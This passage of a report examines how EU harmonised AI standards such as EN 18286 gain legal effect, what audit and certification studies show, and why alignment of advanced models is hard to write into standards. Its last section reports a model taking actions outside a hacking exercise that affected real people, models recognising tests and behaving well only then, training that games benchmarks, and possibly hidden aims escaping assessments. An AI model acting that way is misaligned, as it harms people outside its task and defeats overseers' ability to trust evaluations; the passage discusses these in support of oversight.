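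The Commission has the most control at the beginning and end of this process. In its request for AI standards, it required CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they had helped small firms and civil society to take part. While JTC 21 drafts, the Commission relies on observers. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered with the committee. They explain the law and warn of problems but have no vote.

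The Commission also says it has no power to interfere in technical content, as long as the standards bodies follow the procedure and the text matches the law. For a stop control, technical content is hard to separate from compliance with the law. The choice between one second and two looks technical, but an official could argue that a system that runs on for ten minutes has not been interrupted in the sense of Article 14.

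The assessment of EN 18286 took three months at most, after more than three years of drafting and voting. Officials had been commenting on the drafts, so the final version probably didn't surprise them much.

### What EN 18286 asks of a provider

EN 18286 contains requirements and guidance for a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. It applies to providers in any sector and belongs to a wider suite of AI standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). BSI, the British national standards body, says on its product page, *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), that the standard is mainly for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service.

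The legal duties behind it are in Article 17 of the AI Act, which the draft aimed to cover comprehensively, as Adam Leon Smith explained during the public enquiry. Take a company that sells software for ranking patients in an emergency department, which a nurse must be able to stop. Among other things, Article 17 requires the company to have:

- a strategy for complying with the Act, including when it changes the software
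- procedures for testing the software before, during and after development, and a schedule for the tests
- a list of the standards it applies and, where it does not fully apply a harmonised standard, another way of meeting the law
- a system for monitoring the software after sale and procedures for reporting serious incidents
- a description of which managers and staff are responsible for each task

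A company can fail these requirements, for example if an auditor asks to see the test plan for the stop control and nobody has written one. But the limit on how long the software may take to stop belongs in the standard on human oversight, which JTC 21 has not finished. Until then, the company can choose its own limit, test the software against it and file the results. Article 17 also allows smaller providers to have simpler procedures, as long as these are rigorous enough to ensure compliance with the Act.

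The enquiry draft, which Slovenia's standards institute dated 1 January 2026 (SIST, 2026), has the same title as the finished standard. The shared title is little evidence about the clauses, because the working group could still change them in the months after the enquiry.

Published reactions are mostly favourable. Prickett's *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* calls the draft "a landmark step forward" and advises compliance managers to start preparing. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) promises consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, and says the consumer organisation ANEC pressed for clear requirements from the beginning. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) presents the standard as a structured way to meet Article 17.

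ANEC helped to write the standard and BSI sells it, so neither is a neutral judge. A better measure would be whether providers that follow EN 18286 sell safer systems, but the main high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. Companies that already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have to check their procedures again if they want to rely on EN 18286.

### What an authority has to show

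Suppose JTC 21 finishes its standard on human oversight, the Commission cites it, and the maker of the emergency-department software says it has followed the standard. A nurse then complains that the software kept reordering patients for ten minutes after she pressed "stop". The national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, can demand documents and test the software. What the authority has to prove depends on what went wrong.

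| What the authority suspects | What it has to show | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The provider did not follow the standard | The software breaks a clause, such as a time limit | The provider loses the presumption on that point and has to prove compliance in another way |
| The standard does not cover the duty | The annex that matches clauses to the law leaves it out | The provider has no presumption on that point |
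| The provider followed the standard, but the standard is too weak | The software fails the requirement in the Act itself | The authority can act against the provider and report the weakness; if the Commission agrees, it has to review the standard's citation |
| The software complies with the Act but is still dangerous | The software puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | The authority must order the provider to remove the risk |

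It is much easier to prove that software missed a time limit than that it failed a general legal duty. If the standard requires a halt within five seconds, the authority only has to time it. But if the standard only requires a halt "within an appropriate time", the provider can claim to have followed it, and the authority has to show that ten minutes is too long under Article 14. That could take medical evidence and expert witnesses, and the nurse would be better off if no standard had been cited.

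EN 18286 does not put her in that position, since a presumption about a company's procedures does not prove that its stop control works. Even how the presumption applies to quality management is slightly unclear. In its revised request, the European Commission describes Article 40 of the Act as a presumption that high-risk systems meet Articles 9 to 15, but EN 18286 supports Article 17. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission referred more broadly to "the essential or other requirements" that a standard aims to cover.

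A provider that follows EN 18286 is probably safe in practice, because the Commission requested the standard for Article 17 and then cited it. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026, so a provider's lawyers should check the current wording of Article 40 before making promises to customers.

### When a standard becomes part of the law

The EU's Court of Justice settled the legal status of harmonised standards in a dispute about a damaged building. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The contract called for stone that met an Irish standard, the national version of a harmonised European one. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice had the power to interpret a harmonised standard.

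In October 2016 the Court ruled that the standard was part of EU law. A private organisation had written it, but the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and published the reference, and EU law gave the result legal effects. The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not decide the contract dispute, because that presumption existed to help goods move between EU countries. An Irish judge could still find that the stone was not what the buyer had paid for.

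Both parts of the judgment could help people who depend on a stop control. If a cited standard requires software to stop "immediately", a national court can ask the Court of Justice what the word means. At ISO and IEC, by contrast, a nurse who wanted a clarification would have to persuade an organisation entitled to request one to do so for her. A hospital might also win a breach-of-contract claim against a supplier even if the supplier had followed the standard.

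The Court based part of its reasoning on the European Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies. The Commission accepts that responsibility and lists the improvements it has made since. For example, it wrote guidance for the officials who check standards and moved citations from the Official Journal's series for notices to the series for legislation. It also lists its handbook on standardisation, but the edition cited dates from 2015, the year before the judgment.

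If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org in the United States and Right to Know in Ireland, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on the safety of toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, including copyright. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both that ruling and the Commission's refusal because it found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure, as Euronews (2024) reported.

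The Court did not abolish copyright in standards, but the Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. A patients' association can therefore request EN 18286 from the Commission instead of buying a copy. On the Commission's reading, this right began only when the standard was cited on 14 October 2026, by which time the association could no longer get the wording of that edition changed.

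### Refusing, restricting or replacing a standard

The Commission can prevent a weak standard from taking legal effect by refusing to cite it, as it did with the lift standard that failed accessibility requirements. It told the Ombudsman that problems at this stage were common when it used outside consultants to assess finished standards. Standards then faced rejection or further revision.

For AI, the Commission tries to avoid having to reject standards by commenting on the drafts. This saves time, but the main argument about a stop clause may then take place in a confidential meeting. The Commission has pressed CEN and CENELEC to speed up, so it may also be reluctant to reject what they deliver.

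A member state or the European Parliament can file a formal objection if it believes that a harmonised standard does not fully meet the legal requirements it is meant to cover. If the Commission has already cited the standard, it decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. In 2015, after such an objection, the Commission cited a standard for earth-moving machinery but excluded the clause on the driver's view. Manufacturers could rely on the rest of the standard, but had to prove in some other way that drivers could see well enough. The Commission could likewise exclude a weak stop clause and let providers rely on the rest of the standard on human oversight.

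A campaigner cannot file an objection herself, but she needs to persuade only one government to file one. That should be easier than winning over enough of CEN and CENELEC's 34 national members to defeat a draft. But the Commission would be reviewing its own decision, so she would need strong evidence, such as incident reports or failed tests. There has been almost nothing to object to under the AI Act so far, because EN 18286 was the first standard cited.

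The Commission can also replace a missing or inadequate standard with common specifications. Article 41 of the AI Act allows this if the standards bodies refuse the Commission's request, miss the deadline or deliver standards that do not comply with the request, or if their standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". Civil society groups should find this last ground useful, since they can argue it without being experts in software testing. But the Commission cannot adopt common specifications where it has already cited a standard for the same requirements, or expects to do so within a reasonable time. A group that wants common specifications on stop controls should therefore make its case before the Commission cites a weak standard.

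Common specifications are also stricter than harmonised standards in that a provider departing from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

The Commission has issued common specifications at least three times for medical devices, covering the reprocessing of single-use devices, certain high-risk diagnostic tests, and products such as coloured contact lenses. In February 2026 it had no plans to issue any for AI, even though JTC 21 was already late. The Commission said it might publish guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if a finished standard proved inadequate. Guidance could help a company design a stop control, but would not give the company a presumption of conformity.

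### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Outsiders could use these remedies better if they could see a clause getting weaker while JTC 21 could still repair it. On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was not doing enough to make the process transparent and accountable. It argued that the two judgments made harmonised standards part of EU law, so the Commission had to apply the principles of openness and the rule of law to how standards bodies write them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers, require consultants to name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

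The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. The European Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, so drafts, minutes, agendas and experts' contributions are not part of EU law. It concluded that the public interest the Court had recognised in 2024 does not extend to these documents. The Commission said that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, so the law on access to documents obliges it to refuse.

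The Commission is right that a draft is not yet law. But a bill is not yet law either, and the EU publishes legislative proposals and amendments while lawmakers are still debating them. The Court said nothing about drafts, but that doesn't settle the matter in the Commission's favour. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

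The commercial argument is stronger for drafts, which national bodies sell during the enquiry, than for a list of experts and their employers, which few people would pay for. Some confidentiality is also reasonable, since an engineer may speak more freely about a product's defects if her employer's competitors cannot read the minutes. But the standards bodies' code of conduct already restricts participants from revealing who said what, and publishing a list of employers would not require attributing remarks to anyone.

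The Commission's digital department had refused Corporate Europe Observatory's own request, saying it did not hold the documents, yet five officials in one of its units had access to JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' platform. A court could decide whether the Commission holds documents that its officials can open on someone else's platform. The question did not reach court because Corporate Europe Observatory never asked the Commission to review the refusal, which applicants normally have to do before they can sue. The next applicant might do better to ask for the comments officials wrote when they reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, because the Commission could hardly say it does not hold those.

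Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had meaningfully reviewed their work and was trying to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to "use the means at its disposal" to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

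The Ombudsman's decision clears the Commission of breaching its administrative duties, but that does not mean JTC 21 is open enough. She cannot compel the Commission to follow her suggestions. Still, the Commission has considerable leverage over the standards bodies. It already puts reporting duties into its requests, so it could add a duty to publish minutes and experts' employers. It could attach similar conditions to its funding for the standards bodies, which are also legally obliged to send it drafts when it asks. New conditions would probably come too late for most of the current AI standards, but they could apply to the revisions.

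### Where no authority cites the standard

Outside the EU, companies often follow an AI standard because a customer has written it into a contract or a call for tenders. A hospital in any country could require its software supplier to meet EN 18286, and could sue if the supplier did not. Patients usually couldn't sue for that breach, because they are not parties to the contract. A law can give a standard more weight through a "safe harbour", which protects companies from liability if they follow a recognised framework.

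The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, contains a narrow version of this. It bans certain uses of AI, such as deliberately inciting people to harm themselves, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The Act names the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, but accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks.

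ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly qualify, even though the European Commission rejected it for Article 17. Texas has no equivalent of EU citation, where an official first checks whether the text gives enough protection. If the attorney general disputed the defence, a court would decide, after the violation, whether the framework counted and whether the company had followed it. The defence gives companies a reason to look for their own violations, which the EU's presumption does not. But the Act does not generally require that a person be able to stop an AI system, so a Texas hospital that wants a five-second limit would need to put it in the contract.

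## Checking whether certified organisations comply

Suppose the Texas hospital's contract has no five-second limit and says only that a nurse must be able to stop the software "promptly". A compliance manager at the supplier will probably decide how fast that is, perhaps using a template that a consultant has already sold to three competitors. An auditor then checks that the supplier follows its own rule. By the time an injured patient's lawyer disputes the meaning of "promptly", the supplier can answer that the whole industry reads it the same way.

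### How procedures come to count as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described this process in US employment law, most fully in her book *Working Law* (2016). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define it. Personnel managers and lawyers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies, complaints procedures and equal-opportunity offices, which employers copied from one another. As these measures became common, judges began to treat them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that a law regulates help to decide what it means.

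In a 2011 study of 1,024 federal decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and her colleagues found that judges deferred to employers' procedures more often over time. Edelman did not claim that such procedures are always ineffective. A complaints office can help a worker if its staff are independent and investigate properly, but a judge who checks only that the office exists won't learn whether they do.

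Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied her theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws and settlements require things such as "appropriate" measures or a "comprehensive" privacy programme. Companies responded by appointing privacy officers, filling in impact assessments and buying compliance software. Waldman argues that these steps often took the place of protecting people's data, since a company could show a regulator complete paperwork without having changed its product.

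Facebook's experience fits his argument. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the company to hire an outside assessor every two years. In 2017 the accountancy firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, although the report covered a period in which Facebook had learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained Facebook users' data.

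A vaguely worded requirement that an AI system can be stopped could follow the same pattern. Suppliers would write a shutdown procedure, auditors would come to expect one, and a supplier without the document would look negligent even if its software stopped instantly. Edelman's theory explains how this could happen, but we need evidence from certified companies to know how often they neglect their written procedures.

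### Who does the checking

A company can assess itself, which is cheap and leaves the work to people who know the product. It can also pay a certification body to audit it and issue a certificate. An accreditation body, usually one per country, checks the certification bodies, partly by watching their auditors at work. A certification body can sell certificates without accreditation, though, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's name on the certificate.

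ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. The auditor first reads the company's documents to judge whether it is ready for the second stage. The auditor then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows those documents. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year. The certification body may not act as a consultant on a management system it certifies. It also may not let a client put the certification mark on a product, such as the casing of a care robot, because the auditor has assessed how the company is run, not the product.

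ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors need to know about AI. This should help, because an auditor whose long experience is in factory quality management may accept a risk assessment that an AI specialist would reject. But even the specialist has no limit on failed stops to enforce, because ISO/IEC 42001 leaves that to the company.

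The company also usually chooses its auditor and pays the bill. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and three other economists, shows how much this can matter. It covered 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. For a random selection of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants they audited polluted less.

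The Gujarat auditors measured smoke against a fixed limit, so a second measurement could expose a false report. An auditor who has to judge whether a shutdown procedure is "appropriate" can please the client with much less risk of getting caught.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's product laws offer several routes for checking compliance, which Bisconti and Galisai describe as running from internal control to full quality assurance with an outside body. A "notified body" is an outside assessor that a member state has designated. Article 43 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, assigns high-risk systems to these routes roughly as follows.

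| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Software for recruitment, welfare benefits, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems without such standards, or where the provider has applied them only in part | A notified body |
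| AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever that product's own law requires |

Under internal control, the provider checks its quality management system against Article 17, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration that the system complies. A notified body looks at much the same material, but it can demand further tests and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

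No one outside the company has to test the stop control in software that ranks benefit claims before a government starts using the software. A market surveillance authority may test it later, probably after a complaint. For biometric systems, citing a weak harmonised standard would give providers a presumption of conformity and could also let them skip assessment by a notified body, which might have noticed the weakness.

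Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that providers' wide discretion and industry's role in writing standards could weaken the Act's constraints on AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. They also point out that assessing a system before sale assumes that its boundaries and risks will stay fairly stable afterwards. That assumption holds better for a lift than for an agent that can pick up new tools and tasks.

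### ISO 14001 in the factory

ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems, dates from 1996 and has the same basic design as ISO/IEC 42001. A company has to set goals, assign responsibilities and audit itself, but the standard sets no limits on pollution. Ferron Vilchez (2016) lists pressure from markets and customers among the main reasons firms consider adopting it worth the expense. A firm with that motive has more reason to get the certificate than to reduce its pollution.

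Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, studied what the standard had changed at nine Canadian plants, including paper mills, an aluminium smelter and a mine. All had been certified for at least two years. He toured the sites, collected their pollution data and held 82 interviews with environmental specialists, managers and production workers. At most of the plants, employees treated the audit like a school exam. They opened the manuals shortly before the auditor came, in some cases for the first time. One worker recalled the company training staff two or three days before the certification audit, and another asked whether ISO 14001 was about the environment or quality.

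Nearly 60% of the people he interviewed thought certification had improved environmental performance, but few could give a convincing example. The plants' figures did not support this view. At the aluminium smelter, emissions of fluorides and dust per tonne of metal fell in the years before certification and rose afterwards. Managers at a bus factory pointed to lower waste and energy use, but this reflected a fall in production. At a magnesium plant, emissions fell at about the same rate as before certification.

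Boiral also found some useful changes. A lumber company cut its use of chemicals by 73% through programmes it introduced along with ISO 14001. Several plants improved their emergency plans, and two answered complaints from the public faster. Environmental specialists could more easily get money and attention from senior managers. But none of the nine plants showed a clear improvement in its main environmental problems that Boiral could attribute to the standard.

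Boiral's sample of nine plants is too small to show what happens at certified companies in general, and he had no matching group of uncertified ones. His study is better evidence of how a company can pass an audit while its staff ignore the system for most of the year.

In 2011, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared the environmental performance of certified and uncertified facilities. The certified facilities in their sample, taken together, did not perform significantly better. When they separated the certified facilities by how well each had implemented the standard, only those that had implemented it well outperformed the uncertified group. Good and poor implementers had the same certificate, so a customer could not have used it to tell them apart.

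Yin and Schmeidler (2009), in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, give an idea of how common each kind is. They surveyed 3,196 US certificate holders and analysed 356 of the 421 replies. About 40% of facilities had integrated the standard into daily work to a large or very large extent, and almost 11% had made little or no effort to do so. The real share of paper systems may well be higher, because the respondents were environmental managers with reason to praise their own systems, and only about one in eight of those invited replied.

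Some facilities went beyond the standard's requirements, for example by setting specific performance goals and measuring progress towards them. On a five-point scale, each extra point for doing this went with a rise of about 0.3 points in reported environmental improvement, compared with 0.2 for integrating the standard into daily work. Managers were rating their own plants, but their answers suggest that a process works better when it is tied to a measurable result.

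### OHSAS 18001 and injuries at work

The most encouraging evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification bodies' records for 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They estimate that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

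Careful employers may be more likely to seek a certificate, so the researchers paired each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how injuries changed at both, as Toffel explains in BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. If injuries fell from ten a year to six at a certified factory, and from ten to eight at its uncertified match, the researchers would attribute two of the four avoided injuries to certification, because the other two would probably have been avoided anyway.

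BSI, which sells such certificates, goes too far in calling the benefit conclusively proven in its report, because the study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces in one country. Matched workplaces can still differ in ways that the data do not record. For example, one may have a new plant manager who cares about safety and also wants a certificate. The design is still much stronger than a survey of managers, and a fall of one-fifth means that many people avoided injury.

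Spanish data look quite different. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a national survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The differences in minor and serious accidents were not statistically significant, but the difference in deaths was, with a rate about twelve times higher at certified firms. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that certification was more common in sectors with worse accident records, where firms have more to prove to customers and regulators, so the higher rate does not show that certification causes deaths.

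### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from who seeks a certificate. If certification cut injuries at every mine from ten a year to eight, and offices, which rarely seek certificates, had one injury a year, a survey taken on a single day would make certified workplaces look eight times as dangerous, even though the standard had helped. The US data are biased the other way, because workplaces that sought certificates already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. A study that follows the same workplaces over time, alongside similar uncertified ones, can remove much of this bias, but the Spanish survey could not do that.

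An average can also hide a real effect at some companies. Aravind and Christmann found that certified facilities looked no better than the rest overall, but the conscientious ones looked better. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2016), in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, estimated the effect at different levels of toxic release among US makers of transport equipment and found a statistically significant reduction for the top 10% of polluters. Heavy polluters presumably have more cheap improvements left to make.

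What researchers measure matters too. Boiral's interviewees were far more positive than their plants' emissions data, which is a reason to trust recorded injuries over managers' impressions. Injuries may also respond better to management procedures than pollution does. The people at risk work on the site, can report a hazard, and cost the employer money when they are hurt. A river downstream can't do any of this. (That is a plausible explanation, but none of these studies tested it.)

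AI systems seem closer to the river example. If software ranks a person's benefit claim last, that person has no access to the provider's staff and may never learn that an official tried to stop the software. AI also has no equivalent of the US injury statistics. Nobody can repeat the study by Viswanathan and colleagues for ISO/IEC 42001 until someone counts failed attempts to stop AI systems in the same way at certified and uncertified companies.

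### AI certificates and audits so far

Some of the largest AI companies have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Anthropic announced a certificate for its AI management system in January 2025, and Microsoft announced one for Microsoft 365 Copilot the same year.

Every such certificate has a scope statement, which lists the activities and services the management system covers and is worth reading first. For example, Bedrock gives customers access to models from several companies, and a certificate for Amazon's management of the service is not evidence of how each of those companies trained its model. Anthropic's announcement described policies, testing and monitoring, transparency measures and oversight responsibilities, but gave no test results. A hospital that wants to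 know whether a product stops on command would need to ask for the test report, the version tested and the company's reasons for leaving out any safeguard.

The evidence is better on what happens when a law requires an AI audit. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. The law doesn't limit how much these rates can differ, so an employer can publish a large difference and keep using the tool.

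The law also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports a search of 391 employers' websites that found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires for job applicants. An outsider could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tool fell outside the definition.

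In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published a review of how the city enforced the law. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. This resembles the pattern Edelman described, in which employers interpret a vague phrase for themselves and the authority largely accepts their interpretation.

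### Auditing the procedure and testing the product

For the emergency-department software that a nurse must be able to stop, an auditor who checks procedures would ask for the risk assessment, the test plan for the stop control, the test report and the name of the person who approved it. She would interview an engineer and check whether staff dealt with complaints about failed stops as the company's rules require, but she might never open the software.

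An auditor can't read every test record. Suppose one in twenty of a company's records describes a test that never took place. If she picks 20 records at random, the chance that she sees none of the false ones is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even if she does pick a false one, it may look normal.

A tester would install the version that the hospital uses, load it with fictional patients and press "stop". He would watch the patient queue as well as the screen, and repeat the exercise with the network down and the department full. The two of them would find different faults:

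| Fault | Auditor of procedures | Tester of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is responsible for retesting after an update | Finds it in the company's rules | Misses it if today's version works |
| The company ignores complaints about failed stops | Finds it in the complaint records | Misses it unless the fault recurs |
| The test report is for an older version | Finds it by comparing version numbers | Finds it only if the new version fails |
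| The screen shows "stopped" while the software goes on reordering patients | Misses it | Finds it by watching the queue |
| Stopping takes ten minutes when the department is full | Misses it unless the company ran and recorded that test | Finds it by testing at full load |
| A linked program restarts the software a minute later | Misses it | Finds it by continuing to watch |

The last three faults would harm patients soonest, and a company with honest, complete records could have all of them. The first three matter over a longer period, because a product test shows only how one version behaved on one day, and without a working procedure perhaps nobody will repeat the test after the next update.

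Bisconti and Galisai suggest three requirements that would bring the two kinds of check closer together, so that the auditor would no longer have to take the company's word for what happened. Providers would have to supply a ready-made test environment, so that outsiders could easily rerun a test. Logs of safety-related functions would need synchronised clocks and protection against tampering, so that an auditor could compare when the nurse pressed "stop" with when the queue last changed. Providers would also have to decide in advance which changes to a system trigger a new assessment.

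Where the test takes place also matters. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine in the company's offices. After a poor start, better models and oversight tools made it much more successful there. The same system then moved to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A stop control should likewise be tested again on the hospital's own network, with the hospital's own staff.

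The hospital can do much of this itself. Its contract could give it the right to test the stop control on delivery and after every update, and to withhold payment if the software fails. Nurses could also test the stop control once a month on a training copy of the software. Neither step requires a certificate or access to the supplier's files, but both need a time limit in the contract.

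## Writing requirements for the alignment of advanced models

If a hospital's contract limits how long an AI system may take to stop, the hospital can check the stop control with a stopwatch. Suppose the hospital also buys an AI agent that manages beds by reading records, emailing wards and giving instructions to other software. This agent may do a great deal before anyone thinks of stopping it, so besides a stop control, the hospital needs the agent's model to be aligned, meaning that the model reliably pursues what its developers and users intend.

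A committee would struggle to write a clause requiring alignment. If it agrees that a robot's arm must stop within one second, it already has most of a test, because anyone can see whether the arm has stopped. Alignment is a tendency that has to hold in situations nobody has tried, including ones where the model could get away with acting differently. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, but writes in a personal capacity.

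### Counting misbehaviour

Evaluators can count some failures of alignment. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

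A committee could turn this into a clause requiring that, in a set number of runs, the model take no action outside the scope of its task. A model can fail that clause, as this one did in 21% of runs, and another laboratory can repeat the exercise. But the figure depends on the settings. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which is no longer its standard practice, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. If AISI repeated the exercise offline and counted no failures, the reason might be that the model had fewer opportunities to fail.

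A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. METR (2026) raised this problem in March, when it doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was sensitive enough. A model might exceed its instructions on one real task in ten, but recognise 99% of tests and behave perfectly in those. Evaluators would then see a failure rate of 0.1%. The model would have a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, a result that was good evidence of a failure rate below 1% for the care robot. Running more trials of the same kind would only confirm the misleading 0.1%.

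Choosing the test conditions at random stops a manufacturer from tuning a robot to a published list, but it would do less against a model that recognises tests by their artificial style. Companies also report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether their training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks. Writing a benchmark into a standard would give every developer a commercial reason to train for it.

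### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

The best public evidence on how close anyone is to certifying low risk comes from outside reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims cover experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and the alignment assessment. Anthropic rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of these and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two.

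A committee that wanted a threshold would have to assign numbers to such words and decide how to combine them. It could not simply multiply four probabilities, because the four lines of evidence may all miss the same problem. If models hid their aims, the current one could have passed the alignment assessment and its predecessors could have reassured their developers. Anthropic lists related concerns among the report's limitations, including that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

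In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

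Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions. The review also covered only one company, and others may have better or worse evidence.

Even so, their reasoning should worry anyone drafting a certificate. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, the assurance no longer holds once a more capable model replaces it, which may happen soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months.

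A committee might therefore prefer a capability threshold above which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Anthropic already uses such thresholds, but they are also hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So a company and a reviewer with extensive access to its data could both remain unsure whether the same models had crossed a threshold.

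The underlying evidence is also mostly secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But a standards committee may include Anthropic's competitors, and it cannot agree on a threshold using evidence that one member will not show the others.

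METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. A clause that required developers only to "demonstrate that the risk is low" would leave each assessor to decide what counts as adequate support.

### What standards experts told Oxford researchers

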